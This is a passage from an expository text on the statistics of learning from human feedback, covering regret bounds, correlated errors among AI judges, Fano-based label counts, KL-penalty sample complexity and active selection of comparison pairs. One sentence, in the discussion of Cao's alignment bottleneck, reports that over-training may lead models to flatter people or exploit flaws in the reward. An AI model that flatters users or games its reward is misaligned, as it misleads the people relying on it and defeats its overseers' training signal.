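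The exponential enters the guarantee through this division. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such a bound on the regret of VPO, a method that collects new comparisons as it trains. The regret, the total shortfall over T rounds against the best policy, is at most proportional to exp(2r_max + r_max/β) · √T, where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000. The bound on the average shortfall per round falls as 1/√T, so the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average shortfall grows with the square of that factor.

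*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that the problem is real for some methods, and not just the result of a loose proof of the upper bound. In one example, a poor response has reward 0 and two good ones have rewards r_max and r_max − 2. The learner always compares its current response with one from the reference policy, which nearly always gives the poor response. With r_max = 8, the good responses beat the poor one 99.97% and 99.75% of the time, so the labels barely show which of the two is better. Li and Yan prove that, if the reference policy favors the poor response strongly enough, then with probability at least 1/64 the learner's policy stays measurably worse than the best one for up to e^8/2, or about 1,500, rounds. This number of rounds grows exponentially with r_max.

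VPO draws both responses from the current policy, which avoids the weak opponent but can fail in another way. In Li and Yan's example, VPO can keep comparing two bad responses while almost never sampling the good one. The chance of sampling the good response in any round is below exp(−r_max/β), so this exponential comes from how the policy samples, not from the flatness of the curve.

### Replacing the opponent

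Earlier work had conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, disproved this with an algorithm called SE-POPO, where R_max is the largest possible reward gap. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm fixes an opponent, at first the reference policy.
2. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and the rater picks the better.
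3. It updates the policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus for policies that might plausibly beat the opponent often. Earlier methods gave the bonus for plausible high reward.
4. After a set number of rounds, the trained policy becomes the new opponent, and the algorithm repeats the process about R_max times.

An example with one prompt shows why this helps. Suppose the opponent's response is 8 points below the best one, and each stage brings the policy's win rate to within 5 percentage points of the best response's. The best response wins 99.97% of the time, so after one stage the policy wins about 95%, which puts it 2.9 points above the opponent and 5.1 points short of the best. With this policy as the new opponent, a second stage of the same precision cuts the shortfall to 2.2 points, and a third, with the opponent updated again, cuts it to 0.5. To get that close using only the original opponent,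 the learner would have to measure win rates to within 0.02 percentage points.

The proof uses a lemma that replaces the exponential conversion. If the policy's response is at most one point better than the opponent's, the shortfall in reward is at most 20 · R_max times the shortfall in win probability. By the last stage, the opponent is good enough for this to hold on nearly every prompt. The total number of labels then grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

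d · R_max⁷ · log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε²

where d is the number of features that determine the win probability, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The seventh power is steep. With constants ignored, R⁷ is larger than e^R until R passes 21, so the theorem is better evidence that exponential growth is avoidable than that SE-POPO needs fewer labels at ordinary gaps.

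The experiments test the bonus but not the change of opponent, because the practical version of SE-POPO drew both responses from the current policy, according to the appendix. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human raters, and compared three methods that differed only in the loss. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, against 73.0% for XPO, an earlier method with a reward bonus, and 72.4% for plain iterated DPO. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1.

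A separate experiment comes closer to testing the effect of the opponent. Chen and colleagues ran iterated DPO with both responses from the current policy, and again with one response always from the initial model. After three rounds, the win rate against the initial model was 91.2% in the first setup and 89.4% in the second. The paper's text describes a much larger difference in average reward, with the fixed opponent holding back progress. Its table gives the fixed opponent the higher third-round reward, −0.02 against −2.63, but the entries are probably swapped, since the main results list −0.02 for DPO with both responses from the current policy. If so, the experiment illustrates the flat curve, because a 2.6-point difference in reward came with a difference of less than two percentage points in win rate against a weak opponent.

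Li and Yan remove the exponential by comparing each policy with the one just before it. Their regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with only polynomial dependence on everything else. This rate is √T at β = 0 and the slower T^(2/3) at β = 1. They conjecture that removing the exponential unavoidably slows the rate. SE-POPO's faster rate is compatible with the conjecture, because its theorem requires β to shrink towards zero as training lengthens. Li and Yan's proof covers only a fixed list of responses with no prompts, a much simpler setting than a language model.

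### Errors that raters share

Having several raters label the same pair reduces the effect of independent errors. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time, and the majority of a large panel is almost never wrong. But repeated labels add less information than labels on new pairs, because the answer to one question holds at most 1 bit however many people give it. Three such labels on the same pair carry 0.59 bits in total, while one label on each of three unrelated pairs would carry 0.83.

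Adding more raters doesn't remove errors that they all share. Suppose that on one pair in ten, every rater believes the same confident falsehood, and the learner can't tell which pairs these are. A large panel will be wrong on 10% of pairs, so even an unlimited number of raters provides at most 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits per pair. Agreement rates can't reveal the problem, since raters who make the same mistake agree. *TaP* found that language models used as raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the figure for people, but that alone doesn't show they were more accurate.

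Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among AI judges using pairs with trusted labels. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel's average error rate is as variable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. The correlation was 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an infinite panel would be worth fewer than five.

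More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge alone, whereas with independent errors it would have been right about 98% of the time. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, the majority vote was 68% accurate, while the average judge was 71% accurate.

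*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same pattern on a task with known answers, where nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Half of these unanimous mistakes came from calling something a contradiction when it wasn't, so the judges shared a bias.

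A bias does less damage when the learner knows about it, just as a rater who is always wrong can be as useful as one who is always right if the learner knows to reverse the answers. Detecting the bias requires some answers from outside that group of raters. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy, expose shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. When they tested their method for choosing a rule on eight data sets about factual accuracy, it selected plain majority voting every time.

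## How many labels it takes to pick out one policy

Once a developer fixes the starting weights, prompts, responses, training code and random seeds, the trained model depends only on the labels. There are 2^m ways to assign m binary labels, so training can produce at most 2^m different policies. Ten labels allow at most 1,024 policies, and twenty allow at most 1,048,576. If raters might want any one of M policies, training needs at least log2 M labels to be able to produce them all.

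Using a fixed rule to pick each comparison based on earlier labels doesn't raise the limit on the number of policies, just as it doesn't raise the limit on bits. The actual number of policies is often lower because different strings of labels can have the same effect, as all-failure and all-success groups did in Thinking Machines' training.

The limit fails if the person who gives the labels also decides what to label. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes a teacher who corrects a program's labelling of an image. The correct labelling is either A or B, which both label points 1 and 2 as 0 but differ elsewhere. The teacher follows a rule that the program also has, labelling point 1 if A is correct and point 2 if B is correct. The label is 0 either way, so only the choice of point identifies the correct labelling. A user who can choose which of 1,000 responses to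 rate could likewise convey up to about 10 bits by that choice alone, provided the learner has the user's rule for choosing.

### How often the learner must be wrong

A learner with too few labels can still guess. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on how often it guesses wrong. If M targets are equally likely and the learner has received I bits about which one is right, then

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log2 M

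*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains why the inequality holds. Given the learner's guess, finding out whether it is right takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, identifying the true target takes at most log2 M more bits. The learner's remaining uncertainty, log2 M − I, is therefore at most 1 + P(error) · log2 M, which rearranges to the inequality.

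With 2^20 equally likely targets and 10 bits received, the error rate is at least 1 − 11/20 = 45%. An informant who names the right target 55% of the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, delivers 10 bits and so almost exactly meets this bound.

Ten binary labels are far less useful than that informant. They can form only 1,024 strings, and the learner makes one guess per string, so it can be right about at most 1,024 of the million or so targets, which means an error rate of at least 99.9%. Both bounds are correct, but Fano's is looser because it covers every way of receiving 10 bits, including some that ten binary labels can't provide.

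Fano's inequality is more useful than counting strings when raters make mistakes. To pick the right policy at least 90% of the time, the learner needs at least 17 bits from the labels. If raters err 20% of the time, each label carries at most 0.28 bits, so the learner needs at least 62 labels. Counting strings gives a minimum of only 20.

### When a near miss is good enough

Many targets are matters of degree, so no finite number of labels can identify them exactly. Suppose a rater's ideal answer length is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 words, and the developer wants an estimate that is less than 50 words off. If the ideal is one of the 11 lengths 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, an estimate that close identifies which one. A learner that always gets that close must therefore have received at least log2 11 ≈ 3.46 bits.

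Statisticians call such a set of well-separated targets a packing. *Optimality guarantees for distributed statistical estimation* (2014) uses the fact that if any two members are at least 2δ apart, an estimate closest to the wrong member is off by at least δ. This turns Fano's bound on wrong guesses into a bound on the size of the error. Ten independent features like length would need 34.6 bits. Halving the tolerance to 25 words gives 21 lengths per feature and 43.9 bits in total, so doubling the precision takes slightly less than one extra bit per feature.

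The extra bits are few, but each may take many labels to collect. Scarlett and Cevher note that the members of a useful packing can't be too far apart, because then they are easy to tell apart from the data, or too close, because then confusing them does little harm. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) applies this to scores inferred from comparisons, using packings that set a minimum distance between the sets of scores and limit how much the resulting labels differ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label carries 0.0018 bits about whether two responses are tied or 0.2 points apart, but only 0.00045 bits if the possible gap is 0.1 points. Halving the gap cuts the information to a quarter, which is why the number of labels needed to estimate scores to within ε usually grows as 1/ε².

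A learner may also be allowed a few mistakes. Suppose the target consists of 20 two-way preferences, such as verse or prose and long or short, each equally likely either way. This again makes 2^20 targets. If up to two wrong preferences are acceptable, each guess is good enough for 211 targets. Scarlett and Cevher's version of Fano's inequality for approximate answers then replaces log2 M with log2(M/211), or 12.3 bits. With 10 bits received, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls from 45% to 10%.

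Rate-distortion theory limits the average loss instead of using a cutoff. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information between the target and the learner's version of it that keeps the average loss at or below D. For the 20 preferences, where the loss is the share the learner gets wrong, R(D) = 20 · (1 − h(D)).

| Average share of preferences wrong | Bits needed |
|---|---|
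| 0% | 20 |
| 5% | 14.3 |
| 10% | 10.6 |
| 25% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 0 |

By this formula, 10 bits could be enough to get 89% of the 20 preferences right, leaving 2.2 wrong. If a developer instead uses ten error-free labels on ten separate preferences, the learner has to guess the other ten and gets five of them wrong on average.

Comparisons that test several preferences at once come closer to the limit. Suppose one response is in long, formal verse and the other in short, casual prose, and the rater picks whichever satisfies more of three equally important preferences. If the learner assumes that the chosen response matches all three preferences, it makes 0.75 mistakes on average. If it uses the label to learn one preference and guesses the other two, it makes one on average.

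Some preferences also matter more than others. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) imagine an agent that faces N decision problems at once, where the nth can contribute a reward of at most 1/n. With 1,000 problems, the first 100 account for 69% of the available reward. A standard method would still try to learn about all of them. Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm uses the rate-distortion function to choose a simplified version of the environment each round and aims to learn only that.

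### The alignment bottleneck

Wenjun Cao's *The Alignment Bottleneck* combines a packing with Fano's inequality to argue that limits on human judgement put a floor under the error of a model trained on feedback. The argument has four premises:

1. The learner sees only the feedback at the end of the chain from target to judgement to feedback, along with a public context such as the prompt.
2. The judgement carries a limited amount of information about the target, and the feedback carries a limited amount about the judgement. The smaller limit, averaged over contexts, is the capacity C.
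3. There are M possible targets, each with its own suitable action. That action has a loss of at most ε₀ under its own target and at least ε₀ + Δ under any other, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Every action the model might take points to one of the M targets, and if it points to the wrong one, the loss is at least ε₀ + Δ.

If the M targets are equally likely, Fano's inequality then gives

average loss ≥ (ε₀ + Δ) · (1 − (C + 1) / log2 M)

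With 2^20 targets, a capacity of 1 bit and a loss of 1 for every wrong guess, the expected loss is at least 90%. By the same formula, a developer needs a capacity of at least 17 bits to bring that loss down to 10%.

The floor can be much lower when a wrong guess can be nearly right. In one of Cao's examples, the task is ranking and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings, but two rankings may differ in only one of the 36 pairs, so Δ is 1/36. With a capacity of 1 bit, the floor is 2.5%, although a learner that guessed at random would put half the pairs in the wrong order.

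Cao pairs the floor with an upper bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a learner's average loss on new cases by its loss on the training data plus a penalty for how much it has changed its mind. Q is a distribution over models that the developer fixes before seeing the data, P is the distribution after training, and m is the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average loss ≤ loss on the data + √((KL(P ‖ Q) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

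Cao shows that the expected KL divergence is at most m · C, where C is the same capacity as before, plus some further terms. These terms account for what the context reveals about the target, what the model learns about quirks of the data, and how badly the developer chose Q.

When the limit m · C is substituted into the formula, m cancels. With C at 1 bit (0.69 nats), the square root is at least √(0.69/2) = 0.59 however many examples there are. This part of the bound also gets worse as capacity rises, because a better channel lets the data change the model more. For the two bounds to apply to the same loss, the training examples must come from the same mixture of M targets, and the loss on the data must equal the expected true loss given the feedback. To calculate that expected loss, a developer would need to know how feedback relates to what people want.

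Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot get below the floor, because the floor does not depend on m. Cao also suggests that once the useful information runs out, further training fits the raters' habits and biases, which would be consistent with models learning to flatter people or exploit flaws in the reward.

### One target or many

Whether Cao's conclusion applies to ordinary training on ratings depends on what the labels are about. In the paper's definitions, the model chooses an action based on the context and a single piece of feedback, and its loss depends on the target behind that feedback. Each training example has its own target, independent of the others. The proof also treats the target as independent of the context, so the context can't contain earlier labels about the same target.

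This describes a service that gets one rating from each new customer and must work out what that customer wants. The service can use ratings from a million other customers to learn how to interpret feedback, but those ratings carry no information about which of the M wishes the new customer has. The floor doesn't depend on m here, because it holds even for a service that interprets feedback perfectly.

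RLHF usually collects many labels about one target, such as a company's idea of a good answer. If the labels are independent once the target and the prompts are known, Scarlett and Cevher's lemmas limit the total information to the sum over labels, or m · C. The floor then becomes

(ε₀ + Δ) · (1 − (m · C + 1) / log2 M)

and falls as labels accumulate. For 2^20 targets and a loss of 1 for each wrong guess, it takes these values:

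| Labels about one fixed target | Floor if raters never err | Floor if raters err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 94% |
| 10 | 45% | 81% |
| 19 | 0 | 69% |
| 40 | 0 | 39% |
| 69 | 0 | 0 |

A lower bound of zero on the error probability means only that Fano's inequality no longer rules out success. After 19 error-free labels, the learner can still be right at most half the time, because 19 binary labels can form only 2^19 different strings, enough to identify half of the targets.

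The upper bound also improves. Labels can't carry more than log2 M bits about which of M targets is the right one, so m · C is no longer a sensible estimate of how much the model changes. If the model learns little about quirks of the data and the developer chose Q well, the square root for 20 bits (13.9 nats) and 1,000 labels would be about 0.08 instead of 0.59.

More labels stop helping when they all depend on the same flawed judgement. Suppose a company wants a model to satisfy 20 particular preferences, but its guideline for raters gets 12 of them right and settles the other eight arbitrarily. A million labels could teach the model the whole guideline, but they would carry only 12 bits about what the company wants, and the model would still get four of the 20 preferences wrong on average. Mistakes that raters make independently on each pair don't have this effect, because each new judgement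 still adds some information.

*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) analyses an extreme case in which a language model supplies the labels by following a written instruction. In one example, a developer asks for comments to be labelled toxic or safe, and by "toxic" means only literal insults. The instruction doesn't mention sarcasm, so the labelling model may count "That was a brilliant move, genius" as toxic. It would produce the same labels whichever reading the developer had in mind, so the labels carry no information about which reading is right. If more than one label is acceptable on a share D of the comments, any learner has a worst-case error rate of at least D/2 (15% when D is 30%), however many labels it sees.

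Anahtarci counts a label as acceptable if the labelling model gives it at least a set probability. In a test on a small Qwen model, one wording of the instruction produced a floor above zero, but a paraphrase and versions with exact rules did not. The measurement therefore depends on the model and the wording, and it doesn't show that people would find the instruction ambiguous. When Anahtarci wrote out two complete readings, they failed the check required for applying the floor. Labels from a different source could also remove the floor. If the only question were whether sarcasm counts, the developer could settle it by labelling one sarcastic comment.

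Cao's theorem therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion suggests. It shows that labels about other targets can't make up for too little feedback about this one. Establishing a fixed floor for many labels about one target requires the further assumption that they all depend on a judgement with limited content. That content then replaces C. This assessment is based on the paper's definitions, not on experiments.

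### How many labels a KL penalty saves

Bit counts give a lower bound on the number of labels needed, while sample complexity results give a number that is sufficient for a particular algorithm under stated assumptions. Recent results measure success by RLHF's usual objective, the average reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. A policy is ε-optimal if its value on this objective is within ε of the best achievable value.

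The penalty changes how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, and a learner that ranks two responses in the wrong order loses the full difference between their scores. With n labels, the learner can't reliably order responses whose scores differ by less than about 1/√n, so guaranteeing a shortfall below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

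With the penalty, small errors in the scores cause only small shifts in probability. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the fact that a policy's shortfall is exactly β times its KL divergence from the best policy. In the South African president example with β = 1, the best policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 88.1% of the time. A learner that estimates the two-point gap as 1.8 gives it 85.8% of the time and falls short by 0.0023 points. Halving the error, with an estimate of 1.9, cuts the shortfall to 0.00055, about a quarter as much. Because the shortfall shrinks with the square of the error, it falls as 1/n, and about 1/ε labels are enough. For ε = 0.01, that is a hundredth as many labels as without the penalty, ignoring constants.

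*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) gave the first guarantee of this order. It also proved that, for small enough ε, any method needs at least about log N / (βε) observations of the reward, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. Log N is again the bit count, up to the choice of units, so each bit takes about 1/(βε) observations.

That guarantee required the reference policy to cover every response well. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) showed that when the data are collected in advance, covering the responses that the best policy gives is enough. Their algorithm lowers its estimate of a response's score where the data are thin. They extended the result to comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model and proved that some dependence on coverage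 is unavoidable. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtained the same 1/ε growth with the two distributions in the penalty swapped.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, dropped the adjustment for thin data. Their learner fits a reward function to the comparisons and uses the best policy for that function as it stands. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the true reward function is among the N candidates, the policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ after

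(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · K · ln(N/δ) / ε

labels. K measures how well the data cover the reference policy's responses and equals 1 if the data match that policy exactly. With K = 1, β = 1, N = 2^20, δ = 5% and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 203,000 labels to learn a reward function that takes 20 bits to name. Much of the excess is caution in the proof, but rewards this close together also make poor signals, since even the best response beats the worst only 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the formula gives 130 trillion labels. The growth in 1/ε is therefore more informative than the total.

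Wu and colleagues also studied learning from comparisons collected during training, where each round compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The learner's regret grows as log T over T rounds, while methods without the penalty can't generally beat √T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T but multiplies √T by about 32. The learner needs no bonus for trying uncertain responses, because the best policy for any candidate reward function keeps each response's probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its reference value. This factor is about 2.7 at β = 1, so the learner keeps sampling everything, but it rises to about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This guarantee and the one for data collected in advance also have versions for raters whose choices don't fit any set of scores.

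In simulations with six possible actions and β = 1, this simple learner had only slightly higher regret than methods that add a bonus for uncertainty. Its regret bound contains e^(1/β) and the eluder dimension, a measure of how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier comparisons can still predict a new one badly. The eluder dimension can be very large for flexible models. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes it from the bound, but adds another factor of log T and a steeper dependence on β. The paper's analysis gives the simple learner a better guarantee than methods with an explicit uncertainty bonus when the penalty is strong, and a worse one when it is weak.

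Changing β also changes what counts as success. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that with a strong enough penalty, the reference policy may already be accurate enough without any data. For rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy's shortfall is at most 1/(8β), so at β = 12.5 the policy is 0.01-optimal without any labels. If the penalty is weak enough that β ≤ ε, the advantage disappears, because 1/(βε) is then no smaller than 1/ε². An optimal policy under the penalty can still behave badly. In the president example with β = 1, it answers "Jacob Zuma" 12% of the time, and collecting more labels won't change that unless the developer also lowers β.

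## Choosing which responses to compare

A thousand labels can carry hundreds of bits or almost none, depending on which responses the rater sees. Developers often pair responses at random. In active learning, the learner picks the pairs using what it has learned so far. Rater error limits how much information a label can carry, so the possible saving depends on how much random pairs already provide. If raters err 10% of the time, a label can carry at most 0.53 bits. If random pairs provide 0.1 bits per label on average, perfect selection would need about a fifth as many labels. If random pairs provide 0.4 bits, perfect selection would still need about three quarters as many.

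### Information gain

The information gain of a comparison is the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the target. Calculating it directly would mean working out the learner's new beliefs after each possible answer to each candidate pair. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this by using the fact that mutual information is the same in both directions:

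information gain = H(L) − E_T[H(L | T)]

The first term is the entropy of the learner's prediction of the label L, and the second is the part of that entropy due to rater noise, averaged over the targets T that the learner considers possible. Suppose a rater is equally likely to want short answers or long ones, and picks the answer they want 95% of the time.

| Pair | Chance that A wins if the rater wants short answers | Chance that A wins if the rater wants long answers | Predicted entropy | Rater noise | Information gain |
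|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical answers | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is right and B is wrong, same length | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| A is short and B is long, both right | 95% | 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

A learner that looked only for labels it couldn't predict would choose the nearly identical answers as readily as the short and long ones. Houlsby and colleagues point out that this rule, called maximum entropy sampling, can repeatedly select questions whose answers are mostly noise. Information gain favours pairs on which the learner's hypotheses make confident but contradictory predictions. The developer can also restrict the same formula to the part of the target they care about, so that the learner doesn't use labels on the rest.

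*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast its owner would like it to move. The ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better splits the range in half, but the owner can hardly tell the two apart. Suppose the owner's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and a speed loses one point for each metre per second it is from the ideal. The answer then carries 0.007 bits. Asking about 2.5 and 7.5 also splits the range in half, but that answer carries 0.74 bits, about a hundred times as much.

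Robot-learning methods of the time often chose questions by "volume removal", which aims to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score on this measure. They suggest that the method had worked in practice only because the optimiser usually got stuck on some other question before finding this one. In their simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning, and people who answered questions from both methods found the information-gain questions easier.

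Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so these methods pick the best next question and then repeat. Redundancy is a problem when a developer sends out many pairs at once. If a batch holds 64 pairs that each compare a short answer with a long one, each label would carry 0.71 bits by itself, but all 64 together can't carry more than 1 bit about which length the rater prefers.

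### Ranking items on a known map

Selection can save far more comparisons when the learner knows how the items relate to one another. Ranking 1,000 items takes log2(1,000!), or about 8,530, bits if any order is possible, and each comparison provides at most one bit. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume instead that every item has a known position in a d-dimensional space, and that the rater has an unknown ideal point in the same space and always prefers the item closer to it.

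With one dimension, the items could be answers of 100, 200 and 400 words. Three items have six possible orders, but someone who prefers answers closer to an ideal length would never rank the 200-word answer last, so only four orders remain. Each comparison shows which side of the midpoint between two lengths the ideal length is on. 1,000 answers form 499,500 pairs, and if no two midpoints coincide, they divide the line into 499,501 intervals, each with its own ranking. If each comparison halves the number of remaining intervals, it takes 19 labels to find the right one.

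With more dimensions, each midpoint becomes a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the boundaries cut the space into cells. Jamieson and Nowak show that for large n the number of cells, and so of possible rankings, grows in proportion to

n^(2d) / (2^d · d!)

For n = 1,000 and d = 10, this comes to about 168 bits, one-fiftieth of the 8,530 needed without the map.

Their algorithm adds items in random order and goes through the possible comparisons between each new item and the earlier ones. It requests a label only if both answers are still possible given the previous labels, and otherwise infers the answer. The cell that contains the ideal point shrinks quickly, so a new boundary rarely crosses it. Once k items are in place, the chance that a particular comparison with the next item needs a label is at most proportional to d/k². There are k such comparisons, so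 the item needs on the order of d/k labels. Over all n items, the total is on the order of d log n. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum number of labels. If the same held for 1,000 items in ten dimensions, it would need fewer than 340 labels.

Random comparisons do much worse at this task. To be certain of the ranking, the learner needs the labels for every boundary of the final cell, and a random draw is likely to miss some. By Jamieson and Nowak's bound, the learner must label at least 93% of all pairs, or about 466,000, to have even a 50% chance of identifying the ranking in ten dimensions.

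That contrast holds only when the goal is the exact ranking. In the one-dimensional example, 19 random labels determine the order of about 90% of the pairs on average, and 1,000 determine 99.8%. The remaining pairs have midpoints very near the rater's ideal length, so mistakes on them do a policy little harm.

The d log n result is also an average. It assumes that all possible rankings are equally likely, or at least that no ranking's probability exceeds the uniform value by more than a constant factor. Jamieson and Nowak show that even in two dimensions, items can be arranged so that one cell has n − 1 sides. With 1,000 items, a rater whose ideal point fell in that cell would have to answer at least 999 questions, although about 37 bits are enough to specify the ranking.

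The learner needs more labels when raters make errors. If errors are independent, it can repeat each open question and take the majority answer. But a person asked the same question twice may repeat the mistake, so Jamieson and Nowak also give a version that compares both items with others that probably lie between them. They tried it on people's similarity judgements of 100 sounds, using a two-dimensional map. It requested 14.5% of the comparisons, and its rankings differed from the full set of judgements 31% of the time. The map itself differed from those judgements 23% of the time, so most of the error came from assuming that a two-dimensional map fits.

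### Finding a person's ideal point

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, keep the map but try to locate the ideal point itself. If each of its d coordinates is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of length 1, then after i comparisons the average squared error of any method is at least

d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

This bound comes from counting bits. Each label removes at most 1 bit of uncertainty about the point. For a given amount of remaining uncertainty, a Gaussian has the least spread, which is where the constant 2πe comes from. The uncertainty is shared among d coordinates, so every d labels can at best halve the remaining range of each coordinate.

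Under this bound, halving the distance to the true point, which cuts the squared error to a quarter, takes at least d more comparisons. With ten dimensions, reaching a typical error of 0.1 takes at least 30 comparisons, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 40. If raters err 20% of the time whatever the pair, each label carries at most 0.28 bits, so by the same argument each halving takes at least about 36 comparisons instead of 10.

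Progress can be even slower in practice, because rater noise usually depends on the pair. As the learner gets closer to the ideal point, the comparisons that could still narrow down its hypotheses are increasingly near-ties, which raters judge less reliably. Canal and colleagues' guarantee for their own strategy reflects this. One term grows with the logarithm of the required precision, like the lower bound. The other, which vanishes only if raters make no errors, at least quadruples each time the permitted distance halves. They suspect that a better lower bound would also include a noise penalty.

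Their strategy looks for a question with two properties:

1. Each answer has a 50% chance, given what the learner knows.
2. The boundary between the answers cuts across the direction in which the learner is most uncertain about the ideal point.

The robot's choice between 4.9 and 5.1 has the first property, which shows why that property isn't enough. A boundary that cuts across the most uncertain direction leaves most of the plausible ideal points far from it, where the rater can answer reliably. The score for each pair also includes the rater's expected reliability. A version of the strategy that needs less computation runs the boundary through the average of the plausible points. When the spread is large compared with the noise, each answer then has a chance between about 36% and 64%, and the guaranteed information gain approaches 0.95 bits.

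Canal and colleagues tested both versions on a four-dimensional map of 10,000 foods, with simulated users who each answered 80 questions. Both did about as well as maximising information gain directly and clearly better than random questions. Random questions beat two earlier active methods, including a version of Jamieson and Nowak's that repeated each question and took a majority vote. The random learner used a statistical model of rater noise to interpret the answers and the earlier methods did not, so in this test a good model of the rater helped more than choosing questions actively.

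Canal and colleagues built the map from 958,479 judgements about which foods resemble each other, and they don't count these among the labels needed to learn a user's taste. That is reasonable if one map serves many users, but 80 labels would not have been enough without the map. Pretraining gives a language model something similar, since its internal features already place related responses near each other.

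### Active selection for language models

*Reviving The Classics* uses those features to choose pairs for training a reward model, scoring a whole batch at once by the determinant of its Fisher information matrix. The determinant is large only if the batch is informative about many combinations of features, so 64 questions about length would score badly. The experiments covered eight selection rules, three language models and two data sets, with existing reward models supplying the labels instead of people. The determinant rule gave the most accurate reward models for a given number of labels. It worked better with batches of 125 than with batches of 1,000, because frequent retraining let each batch build on the last.

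The largest reported saving comes from a team at Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on choices simulated by a larger reward model. Their system matched ordinary offline RLHF on 200,000 labels after fewer than 20,000. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses.
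2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to the same reward model, predicts the winner of every possible pair.
3. The rater sees the pair on which the predicted win probabilities vary most across the ensemble.

If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance that one response will be preferred over the other, their predictions don't vary, so the rule avoids that pair, much as information gain does. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

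Only part of the tenfold saving comes from choosing pairs. The offline baseline drew every response from the initial model, while the new system drew them from the current policy, which it updated as labels arrived. The new system also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevented the collapse seen in earlier online methods. With these changes but randomly chosen pairs, the system did much better than the baseline, and active selection improved it further.

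Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, though they extrapolated this from curves fitted to at most 200,000 labels. The projection is consistent with the one-bit ceiling. If a million binary labels are enough to reach some level of performance, that level takes at most a million bits, so the offline method would get at most about 0.001 useful bits from each of its billion labels. Such a low yield is conceivable when every comparison is between responses from a model that the policy has long since surpassed.

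In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that the most informative pairs aren't always the best ones to train on. They gathered responses from 30 language models to each of about 60,000 prompts, chose one pair per prompt by various rules and had a language model judge it. They used each rule's data set to fine-tune a model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

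| Rule for choosing the pair | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
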